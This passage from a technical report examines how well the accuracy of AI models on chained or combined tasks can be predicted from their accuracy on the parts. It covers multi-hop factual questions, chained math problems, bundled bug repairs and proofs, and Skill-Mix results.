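This compares with 0.805 without retries. A perfect check at the end of the job, with one rerun of all five steps if the check fails, would give 0.962. It would also take more steps, about 6.0 per invoice on average against 5.2.

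A check serves as what human reliability analysis calls a recovery factor, and real checks sometimes miss errors. A second attempt may also repeat the mistake, for example because the invoice is blurred. The table models this with the formula for high dependence from the same field, which gives a step with a 10% error rate a 55% chance of failing again when retried.

| Check and retry | Forecast for the whole job |
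|---|---:|
| No retry | 0.805 |
| Perfect check, independent retry | 0.986 |
| Check misses 20% of wrong results | 0.948 |
| Check misses 20% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones | 0.920 |
| Perfect check, but high dependence between attempts | 0.892 |
| Check misses 20% of wrong results, and high dependence between attempts | 0.874 |

With a check that misses 20% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones, unlimited independent retries would raise the forecast from 0.920 to only 0.954. Dependence between attempts lowers accuracy more here than the check's errors do, and ordinary component tests don't measure it. The company can measure it by rerunning a step on the invoices where it failed. If the agent misses the rule on 100 of 1,000 test invoices and finds it on 45 of those on a second attempt, the forecast for that step should use 0.45 for the retry instead of the first-attempt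 accuracy of 0.90.

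## Questions that join two known facts

A check can catch a wrong step only if the model writes it down. A model asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set may write "Denmark" and then "Copenhagen", or it may write only "Copenhagen". Each fact it has to retrieve is a *hop*, and the intermediate answer, Denmark, is the *bridge*. Researchers call answering without written intermediate steps *latent reasoning*. The product baseline predicts accuracy especially badly for latent reasoning, because a model can know both facts almost perfectly and still fail to combine them.

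### Running the test

The tester writes three questions for each item. Two ask for a single hop each ("In which country is *Hamlet* set?" and "What is the capital of Denmark?"), and the third joins them without naming the bridge, Denmark. She asks each question in a fresh conversation, then calculates the compositionality gap using only the items where both single-hop answers were right.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B, on 20 joined questions. Both models answered every single-hop question correctly, but Qwen got only 12 of the joined questions right and Gemma got 11, so their gaps were 40% and 45%. With a different wording, Qwen got 14 right and its gap fell to 30%. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark", instead of the final one. With so few items, a measured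 gap of 40% could reflect a true gap from about 19% to 64%.

Chat models tend to write out their steps unless told not to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) therefore told models to fill in a blank, and discarded any reply that gave the bridge first or listed several candidate answers.

Yu and colleagues ask for each fact in several wordings to rule out lucky answers. This removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the usual check, but the measured failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge of the facts explains a small part of the gap.

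They then compared three models that knew the facts about equally well. On questions such as which of two inventions came first, the models failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. Each figure is based on 25 cases or fewer, and if every question offered two options, random guessing would fail 50% of the time. These questions compare two dates, so there is no bridge fact linking one to the other.

### The 2022 result and written steps

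Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). Their main dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,700 questions in 17 categories. Each asks for a fact about the country or year in which a famous person was born, such as the country's currency or that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature.

"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" reports that models in the GPT-3 family failed on about 40% of the joined questions whose parts they could answer. This gap did not shrink as the models grew to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the larger models knew more facts and so answered more joined questions. The gap narrowed when the prompt led the model to write out its steps. In one such method, self-ask, the model writes a follow-up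 question, answers it, and only then answers the original.

Later results partly contradict the finding about size. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). Most of the improvement was among the smaller models, and the gap didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2022 ones because the tests mixed factual questions with arithmetic and translation, and the prompts gave ten worked examples but no instructions, so a model also had to infer the task.

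Writing out the steps still helps. In the same tests, GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%. DeepSeek's two models differed less, with gaps of 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five. On Yang and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o joined facts it could recall 92.8% of the time with written steps and 7.6% without.

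A plausible explanation is that once the model has written "Denmark", the rest of the task is an ordinary single-hop question. Written steps can still go wrong. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that even large models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning chains that were only partly correct, including some with the right number of hops. Some models also took more hops than the question needed. DeepSeek-R1 took extra hops 60% of the time on questions that left the connection between facts implicit.

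### Right answers without both facts

A model can also get the joined question right without combining the two facts. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted in 1984. A model might give that answer because her name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

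In Dolma, an open collection of training text, the person and the answer appear in the same document for 85% of the Compositional Celebrities questions. This suggests that the 40% gap understated how often the models failed to join the facts, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 used shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues built a stricter test, SOCRATES, with 7,232 questions. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded a right answer if the model gave the same answer with the subject left out of the question. The best of 41 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which joined the facts only 8.4% and 7.6% of the time when they knew both. Without these precautions, scores were about three times as high. The strict procedure may slightly underestimate the models' ability, because it excludes some right answers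 but no wrong ones.

Success also varied widely with the type of bridge. GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of questions where the bridge was a country and 5.7% where it was a year. About 96% of the questions in the dataset have a year as the bridge, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on those questions. With equal numbers of the two kinds, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because training text often mentions facts about a country together.

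Language models do sometimes join two facts latently. The developers of OLMo 7B published its training text in training order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that a subject and an answer had never appeared together. The model recalled both facts at some point in training in 110 cases, and it answered the joined question correctly in 13. In 12 of those 13, it learned the single facts before the joined answer.

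*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple check for shortcuts. Alongside "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the tester also gives the model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that answers "Yoko Ono" to either of these didn't need the whole question. This check removed between 10% and 14% of the paper's 82,020 questions, depending on the model. It misses cases where the model has memorised the joined fact.

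As with leaked test questions, memorised answers make a forecast too optimistic when the test contains more famous pairs than the real work does.

### Facts invented for the test

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts, such as whom Russ married and where his wife was born. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including GPT-4o, on the single facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the joined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on joined questions about the other 243 pairs.

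The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and usually answered the joined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The product baseline, which multiplies the accuracies on the single facts, would have predicted nearly 100%.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked a question about that person's favourite language that relied on something the model already knew about Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones, and about 20% of the joined questions. The product baseline is 64%, 44 points higher than the model's accuracy on the joined questions. Still, 20% is well above chance, and the model can't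 have memorised the joined answers because the people were fictional.

The models also sometimes joined two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But models can fail even when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second group was born. Guessing would score 33%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

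### Newer models and a third hop

The strongest models of 2025 do better on real facts. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. He added filler to these prompts (a count from 1 to 300), which raised accuracy although it contained no information about the question.

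We can predict three-hop accuracy from two-hop accuracy, but the prediction depends on why models fail. If they know every fact and fail only at joining, three-hop accuracy should be the two-hop accuracy squared, because a three-hop question requires two joins. If they always join correctly and fail only because they are missing facts, each hop's accuracy is the square root of the two-hop accuracy, and three-hop accuracy should be the cube of that square root.

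| Model | Two hops, measured | Three hops, if only joining fails | Three hops, if only facts are missing | Three hops, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 36% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 10% | 17% | 7% |

The measured scores are much closer to the forecast that assumes errors come only from joining facts. This suggests that each additional join multiplies accuracy by roughly the same factor, much as the product rule multiplies the accuracies of individual steps. However, this evidence comes from only two models, and the three-hop questions may have used harder facts.

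As of October 2026, no comparable figures appear to exist for the strongest models released since then. The more controlled experiments from 2026 mostly use far smaller models.

### Why known facts fail to combine

A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer a two-hop question directly, it has to find the bridge in one layer and use it in a later one. If it finds the bridge too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact.

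Biran and colleagues decoded the internal states of six models at each layer as the models answered joined questions. The bridge, which is the entity that links the two facts, usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model got the joined question wrong. Copying the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between, corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers.

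That range is an upper limit on what a second pass could achieve in practice, because it counts a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The order of bridge first, then answer, may not hold for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that on correctly answered three-hop and four-hop questions, the final answer could be read from earlier layers than the intermediate ones.

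Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the order by training the first fact of each invented pair into a model's lower layers and the second into the layers above. This should have worked if the order were the only problem, but the models still failed. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to write a bridge, such as Russ's wife, in a form that a later layer can't use to look up another fact.

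Some experiments suggest that a model's ability to combine two facts depends on what it saw in training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while others appeared only in single facts.

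For people who had appeared only in single facts, the models correctly answered up to 97% of single-hop questions but only 1–2% of two-hop questions. For people who had appeared in combined text, the models correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions, including ones they had not seen. They reached this accuracy only if the combined text left out the friend's name, as the test questions did. Three-hop accuracy stayed near 1% for everyone, probably because the combined text never went beyond two hops.

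This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' fictional people, who had never appeared in combined text either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They trained a small model on made-up symbols. It could join a new first hop to a second hop it had already practised as part of a combination, but not to one it had seen only as a separate fact. They argue that when a model learns a separate fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers learn only to output it, not to look anything up. Real facts about Scala have probably appeared in many combinations, while Karmim and colleagues' isolated people were linked only to one another.

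They fixed this by running the text through the same layers twice, which let the model answer the missing combinations. In a different synthetic test, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a model looped in this way still answered almost no questions whose bridge had been absent from two-hop training. Their own design did better by turning the bridge back into a token between the two passes. But when they trained it to predict every token, as companies train real language models, its accuracy rose and then fell.

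Evidence from fine-tuning fits the account less well. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), models learned a new fact and then had to combine it with one they already knew. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 26–30% accuracy when the new fact supplied the bridge and 76–80% when it supplied the final answer. A training method designed for the purpose gave 49–63% in the first case. If second hops always needed practice in combinations, the second case should have been harder. However, the 76–80% figures come from only 25 to 40 questions per model.

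A model may also answer without the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite showed up inside the model before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the answer was right. Accuracy was only weakly related to which route the model took. A direct route may work less well for new combinations, but they didn't test that.

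### Forecasting a joined question

Whatever the cause, a forecaster can work with the rates:

composite accuracy = K × (1 − gap) + (1 − K) × s

Here K is the share of questions for which the model knows both facts, and s is its accuracy on the joined question when it doesn't know both.

Suppose the invoice agent has to find the standard VAT rate in a supplier's country. It recalls the correct country for 95% of suppliers and the correct rate for 95% of countries, so K is about 0.90 if the two are independent. The value of s is close to zero. The table shows how much the prompt and the kind of bridge matter, using GPT-4o's rates on SOCRATES. The last row is for a similar job in which the bridge is a year, such as finding the rate that applied in the year a supplier was founded.

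| Prompt and bridge | Gap | Forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps written out, all kinds of bridge | 7% | 0.84 |
| Immediate answer, bridge is a country | 16% | 0.76 |
| Immediate answer, bridge is a year | 94% | 0.05 |

The product baseline is 0.90 in every row. It is a reasonable first guess when the model can write out its steps, and sometimes when the bridge is a country or something else that comes up often and in many contexts in training text. It is far too high when the model must answer immediately and the answer depends on a year, or on two facts the model learned separately through fine-tuning.

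GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a company should measure the gap on its own model, with the prompt and kinds of fact it will use. About 200 joined questions whose parts the model knows are enough to estimate the gap to within seven percentage points. If the agent has to answer immediately, the questions should cover obscure suppliers as well as famous ones, since a model may have memorised a famous supplier's VAT rate.

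## Measured accuracy on chained and bundled problems

A model that writes out its steps joins two facts it knows almost as often as the product baseline predicts. Combining whole problems is a harder test. Researchers usually build these composites from existing question sets, which have answer keys and make it easy to measure how often a model solves each problem alone. In the experiments below, the shortfall from the baseline ranges from about zero to more than 60 percentage points, though accuracy on some composites exceeds the baseline by more than 30 points.

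### Long multiplication and pairs of school problems

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave language models tasks that a person would solve by repeating simple operations, such as multiplying long numbers or working out from clues who lives in which house. Accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time.

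The product rule predicts a much smaller drop. A three-digit multiplication takes nine single-digit products and a four-digit one takes 16. If each product had the same independent chance of error, accuracy should have fallen from 59% to about 39%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the additions and assumes that GPT-4 multiplied digit by digit, which it may not have done.

Hosseini and colleagues measured accuracy on the components directly. They joined questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, into 1,200 pairs in which the first answer becomes a number in the second question. In the first question of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, so six female unicorns live there. In the second question, six becomes the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size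 of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

The researchers also tested each question alone, including the second one with its new number already filled in. On the pairs, most models scored below the product baseline. In four model families, the cheaper model fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the more expensive one, even though the two often scored about the same on single questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, solved more than 80% of a set of difficult competition problems but fewer than 60% of these pairs of school problems.

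Leaked answers don't seem to explain the result, since most models did about as well on questions with changed numbers as on the originals. Some models made more mistakes on the first question when a second one followed it, often by missing a detail such as "per month". Others answered the first question correctly and then got the second wrong. An extra question in the prompt lowered accuracy only slightly if it was unrelated, but more if models had to use its answer.

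Improving a component skill can also widen the shortfall. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B further on GSM8K. After 100 steps, its scores on single questions and on pairs had both risen. By 400 steps, its score on single questions had risen again, but its score on pairs had dropped.

### Chains of up to 16 problems

*R-Horizon* applies the same idea to longer chains of up to 16 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style questions, or up to five from AIME, a harder American competition. A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right. The baseline multiplies the model's success rates on the particular problems in each chain, which avoids the error from averaging over easy and hard problems.

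All the main kinds of model among the 25 tested did worse as the chains grew longer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025 but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If it had solved each problem in a chain independently at 87.3%, it would have solved about 51% of the chains, roughly 26 points more than it did.

Component scores can be poor predictors of accuracy on chained problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of single problems from AIME 2024 and 92.3% from AIME 2025. Raising these rates to the fifth power gives baselines of about 72% and 67% for chains of five problems. The model solved 69.2% of the 2024 chains, three points below the baseline, but only 29.2% of the 2025 chains, 38 points below.

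Each year provided only 28 usable problems for 30 chains. Every problem therefore appears in about five of the five-problem chains, and one that models often get wrong in a long prompt can make a sixth of the chains fail. Memorised answers may also have helped more with the older problems. The linking rule leaves each problem's original answer unchanged, so a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to solve the earlier problems. Two smaller models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, solved final problems after getting earlier ones wrong, and *R-Horizon* suggests that leaked test questions are the reason. Scoring only the last answer would therefore have given much higher figures.

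Most of the extra errors in longer chains were ordinary mistakes on individual problems. Models also sometimes miscalculated the linking number or stopped before answering every problem. R1-Qwen-7B typically went wrong 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into its answer, and the 32B version after 8,000 to 10,000. Models spent more tokens on the early problems than on the later ones. When *R-Horizon* removed the links between problems, R1-Qwen-7B did better but still scored below the baseline, so both the length of the task and the links between its parts seem to affect that model's accuracy.

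Training on chains reduced the shortfall. R1-Qwen-7B was trained further on either single problems or chains, using reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The baselines in the table are the single-problem accuracy raised to the eighth power. They are approximate because only 257 of the 500 problems were suitable for chaining.

| Training problems | Single problem | Eight chained, baseline | Eight chained, measured |
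|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two, reward for the last answer | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
| Chains of two, reward only if both are right | 95.0% | 66% | 26.8% |
| Chains of four, reward for the last answer | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems raised the baseline by 11 points, but measured accuracy fell by three. Of the four trained versions, the one trained on chains of four had the lowest single-problem score and by far the highest score on chains. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the shortfall measured on one version of a model will be the same on the next, even if the component scores barely change.

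### Unrelated problems in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested their accuracy law on 250 pairs of problems from MATH500. For unrelated problems, the law implies the product rule. Ten models answered each problem and each pair eight times. Liu and colleagues later studied retries on the same pairs.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so they measured how far the models strayed from the law as

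deviation = Σ |log A₁₂ − (log A₁ + log A₂)| / Σ |log A₁ + log A₂|

where A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on the two problems, A₁₂ is the accuracy on the pair, and Σ adds up the results for all 250 pairs. A model that follows the law exactly has a deviation of zero. The ten models had deviations between 0.69 and 2.37, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models do not follow the law.

Some of the models probably do break the law, but the experiment can't show which ones or by how much. The measure treats a model that beats the product the same as one that falls short of it. It also picks up a lot of chance variation, because eight answers give only a rough estimate of an accuracy. If a model solved every problem 90% of the time and every pair exactly 81% of the time, its deviation with eight answers to each question would be about 0.85 from chance alone, and four of the ten models scored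 lower than that. For more accurate models, the chance figure rises towards 2 because the denominator shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote 40 questions with 30 versions each, in which the model repeats the same operation between one and 30 times. Average accuracy fell steadily as the repetitions increased. The statistical test used only the rank order of the scores, so the result is consistent with an exponential decline but also with most other kinds of decline.

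### Several bugs at once, and chains of proofs

*CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds composites from four kinds of programming problem and tests two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, along with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each bug-repair task combines two or three real bugs whose fixes change the same files, using a version of the software that contains all of them. An agent gets the code and a list of failing tests but isn't told how many bugs there are. It succeeds if all the listed tests pass.

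In the proof tasks, the model annotates functions in the programming language Rust so that a tool called Verus can prove that they do what they should. In a chain, each function's output is the next one's input, so the model also has to show that each output meets the next function's requirements.

| Task and model | One problem | Two, baseline | Two, measured | Three, baseline | Three, measured |
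|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bug repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 19% | 17.5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Bug repair, Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 67% | 61.5% | 55% | 43.5% |
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Proofs, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Proofs, Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 77% | 69.6% | 68% | 57.9% |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 88% | 69.0% | 83% | 35.0% |

On bug repair, the small model stays within two points of its baseline, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, falls 21 points below its baseline on three bugs. Chance can't explain the 21-point gap. Sol repaired all 200 single bugs, so by the rule of three its true single-bug accuracy is probably at least 98.5%, which would still give a three-bug baseline of about 96%.

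Fang and colleagues conclude that independent failure explains the weak model's decline but not the strong models'. But on three bugs, measured accuracy divided by the baseline is 0.79 for all three models. The match to two decimal places must be partly luck, because the weak model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only about 11 of the 168 tasks and its ratio could easily be 0.5 or 1.2. Still, the data are not good evidence that the weak model loses a smaller share of its expected successes. Its shortfall in percentage points is small mainly because its baseline is only 8%.

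They also counted *interference errors*, which are failures on a composite task whose components the same model solves separately. These made up 8% of failures for Qwen3.5-9B, 39% for Kimi K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved every bug individually and so could only fail this way. The share would rise with the model's strength even if the bugs never interfered with one another. If every failure were bad luck on a particular run, the expected share would be the product baseline, which is the chance that all the components pass their own tests. For pairs, that is 19%, 67% and 100%.

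The compositionality gap is a more useful figure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is about 13.5% with two bugs and 21.4% with three, the same as its shortfall in each case, because its component scores are perfect.

Fixes to the same file can conflict, and a longer list of failing tests makes it harder to work out which code causes which failure. The task limits may also matter, because an agent had 100 turns, 25 minutes and $1.50 whether it had one bug to fix or three.

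Accuracy on the proof tasks is harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol does better than Kimi K3 on single proofs but much worse on chains of three, so ranking the two models by their component scores gives the wrong order for chains. Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures contained errors both inside the functions and in the code that joins them. Whenever Verus rejected its proof, the model had used all ten rounds of corrections, and a chain gets no more rounds than a single function.

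No model completed a proof with ten functions, though the baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol is 54%. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, but each left out required parts of the specification and so proved something easier than the task.

As of October 2026, no published comparison with a product baseline appears to cover more recent models than these.

### When the composite beats the product

The other two kinds of problem require a single answer about a whole program. In complexity analysis, the model reads a chain of functions and chooses one of seven labels for how fast the running time grows with input size. In clone equivalence, it reads two versions of a program, each built as a chain, and decides whether they always give the same results. The table compares a single problem with a chain of ten.

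| Task and model | One problem | Ten, baseline | Ten, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complexity, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Complexity, Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 1% | 38.8% |
| Complexity, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 2% | 35.0% |
| Equivalence, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1% | 10% | 10.8% |
| Equivalence, Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 62% | 73.3% |
| Equivalence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 89% | 72.3% |

Fang and colleagues write that accuracy declines more than independent failures would predict. On complexity analysis, however, both frontier models score more than 30 points above that prediction, probably because the model gives only one label for the whole chain and can misjudge several functions and still choose the right label. Random guessing would score 14%, already far above the baseline. Requiring a correct label for each of the ten functions would test the product rule more fairly and would probably produce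 much lower scores.

Fang and colleagues removed one shortcut by discarding every chain whose correct label was the same as its slowest function's, so the model has to account for how much data each function passes to the next. For example, if a function turns n items into n², a later function that takes time proportional to its input size needs n² steps.

On chained equivalence problems, accuracy depends heavily on whether the two chains are equivalent. To confirm that two chains of ten functions are equivalent, a model has to judge all ten pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly confirmed equivalence for 97.7% of single pairs but 45.8% of chains of ten, where the product rule predicts 79%. Its accuracy at rejecting chains that weren't equivalent stayed near 99%, since it only has to notice the one pair that differs.

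Kimi K3 similarly scored 51.3% on equivalent chains and 94.0% on non-equivalent ones. It beat the baseline overall because half of the test doesn't require every judgement to be right. Some of the high accuracy on non-equivalent chains also reflects a growing tendency to answer "not equivalent" on long chains.

Qwen3.5-9B's score on the equivalence test matches its baseline, but probably by coincidence. It scored 10.8%, while random guessing would score 50%. This suggests that the model usually ran out of tokens before answering, which Fang and colleagues count as an error. Time limits also caused almost all of its failures on chained complexity tasks. Its agreement with the product rule therefore doesn't show that it fails for the reasons the rule assumes.

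### Bugs repaired one after another

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform when they build on their own earlier work. They collected 100 chains of bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. Successive fixes in a chain touch the same code. In one setting, the agent starts each bug with human programmers' fixes for the earlier ones already in place. In the other, it works through the chain and keeps its own code.

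Across seven models and three ways of managing their context, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they built on their own code. GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs and 75.9% of third bugs when it started from correct code, so the later bugs weren't harder. Its rate fell from 62.5% to 28.2% when it built on its own code.

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the agent fixes the same bug when it starts from correct code. When the full conversation history was kept, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs (48%) were chain errors. The agents had usually done too little on an earlier bug. In one example, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, which made a later test fail. Since agents can fail or succeed by luck, some of the 318 would probably have occurred even if the earlier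 code had no effect.

The share of chains with every bug fixed fell only slightly, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The results for GPT-5.5 help explain why. The table compares the product of the model's accuracies on the first, second and third bugs with the share of chains in which it fixed every bug.

| GPT-5.5 | Product of the three accuracies | Every bug fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting from correct code each time | 33% | 24% |
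| Building on its own code | 7% | 23% |

When GPT-5.5 builds on its own code, its failures cluster in the same chains. One bad repair makes the next more likely to fail, but the chain has already failed, so later errors don't reduce the share of chains solved. Multiplying the repair accuracies measured within chains therefore gives a forecast of chain accuracy that is far too low.

The proper product baseline is 33%, calculated from the tests with correct code, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the chains was about ten points lower. About one of those points comes from GPT-5.5 building on its own code. The other nine arise because it fixed all three bugs in fewer chains than it would have if its successes were independent.

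How Jin and colleagues chose the chains may account for much of this. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of its bugs. Suppose that model fixes each bug 60% of the time, independently, and we keep only the chains of three in which it fixes at least two. Its accuracy on the bugs in those chains is 78%, and cubing that gives a baseline of 47%, but it fixed all three bugs in only a third of the chains. Other models that tend to fail on the same bugs would show a weaker form of this effect.

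Keeping the conversation about earlier bugs didn't help on average, though GPT-5.5 gained about five points per bug. Summarising the earlier conversation or giving the editing to a helper model increased the drop.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tested agents on 12 chains of software upgrades, in which each release builds on the agent's work on the previous one. The average success rate was 44.8% over nine combinations of model and settings. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the failure comes from chaining the upgrades and how much from the difficulty of the upgrades themselves.

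### Which way the shortfall goes

The marking rule usually matters most. If a composite counts as solved only when every component is right, as in bug repair, proofs and the *R-Horizon* chains, accuracy usually falls below the baseline, because the composite adds work, such as fitting fixes together or carrying a number forward, and a fixed budget has to cover more problems. If the tester marks one answer that can be right despite several wrong steps, or that depends on noticing a single fault, accuracy often exceeds the baseline.

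The baseline limits how large the shortfall can be. If the baseline is 100%, measured accuracy cannot exceed it. If the baseline is 2%, measured accuracy can fall at most 2 points below it but can rise far above it. Strong models on short chains therefore tend to have positive shortfalls, and weak models on long chains tend to have shortfalls near zero or negative. Dividing measured accuracy by the baseline makes models easier to compare, but the ratio becomes unreliable when the baseline is only a few percent.

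Under all-or-nothing marking, an error that spreads to later steps lowers the score no more than one that doesn't. If the invoice agent finds the wrong order, it will probably compute the wrong amount and write a wrong record too, but that still counts as one failed invoice. The score falls below the forecast when a step is less accurate in the full job than in its separate test, even after all the earlier steps were right. The company can measure this by running the whole job and, at each step, counting failures only among the invoices that were still correct. If the agent misses the rule on 15% of those instead of the 10% in its separate test, and the other steps keep their accuracy, the forecast falls from 0.805 to 0.76.

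## Combining several skills in one answer as models improve

Each test of chained and bundled problems measures a model at one point in time, but a forecaster often needs to predict how a composite score will change when a new model gets better at the components. Some of the best evidence comes from blended tasks, because researchers have varied the number of skills in one short answer and compared models of different sizes, before and after extra training.

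### Skill-Mix scores by number of skills

In *Skill-Mix*, a model has to show k randomly chosen skills in at most k − 1 sentences on a random topic, so it cannot give each skill a sentence of its own. A second model grades the text, which earns full marks only if it meets every requirement in the marking scheme.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested ten models this way. The table gives the share of 100 random combinations on which GPT-4, as grader, gave each model full marks. They stopped testing a model once its score fell below 5%.

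| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Each model had three attempts at every combination, and only the best one counted, so the scores are pass@3. The success rate on a single attempt could be as low as a third of the score. For GPT-4 with five skills, the single-attempt rate would be between 12% and 36%.

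The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2 70B got full marks on 28% of pairs when GPT-4 graded its work, and on 90% when it graded its own. Human graders disagree too. Five researchers who tried the grading differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4. Comparing scores for different numbers of skills under one grader is safer than relying on any single score.

Skill-Mix scores don't seem to be available for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so the table doesn't show how many skills a current model can combine.

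### Whether the combination is new to the model

A model could score well by repeating mixtures from its training text. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating how often a given set of k skills would appear there together with a given topic:

expected appearances = s^k × r × L

Here s is the share of sentences that show a typical skill, r is the share on a typical topic, and L is the number of sentences. With the 17 most common skills removed, estimates from a public collection of training text are at most 0.0144 for s, 0.0022 for r and 50 billion for L. A set of five skills plus a topic then appears at most 0.07 times on average, so the training text can contain at most about 7% of such combinations.

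GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of them, under stricter marking that gave no points for a skill if the text mentioned its name. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of its successes combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together. That conclusion requires a score above about 10%, but with 12 successes in 100 draws, the true rate could be from 7% to 20%. The evidence for new combinations is much stronger with six skills, where the expected number of appearances is 0.001 and GPT-4 scored 8%.

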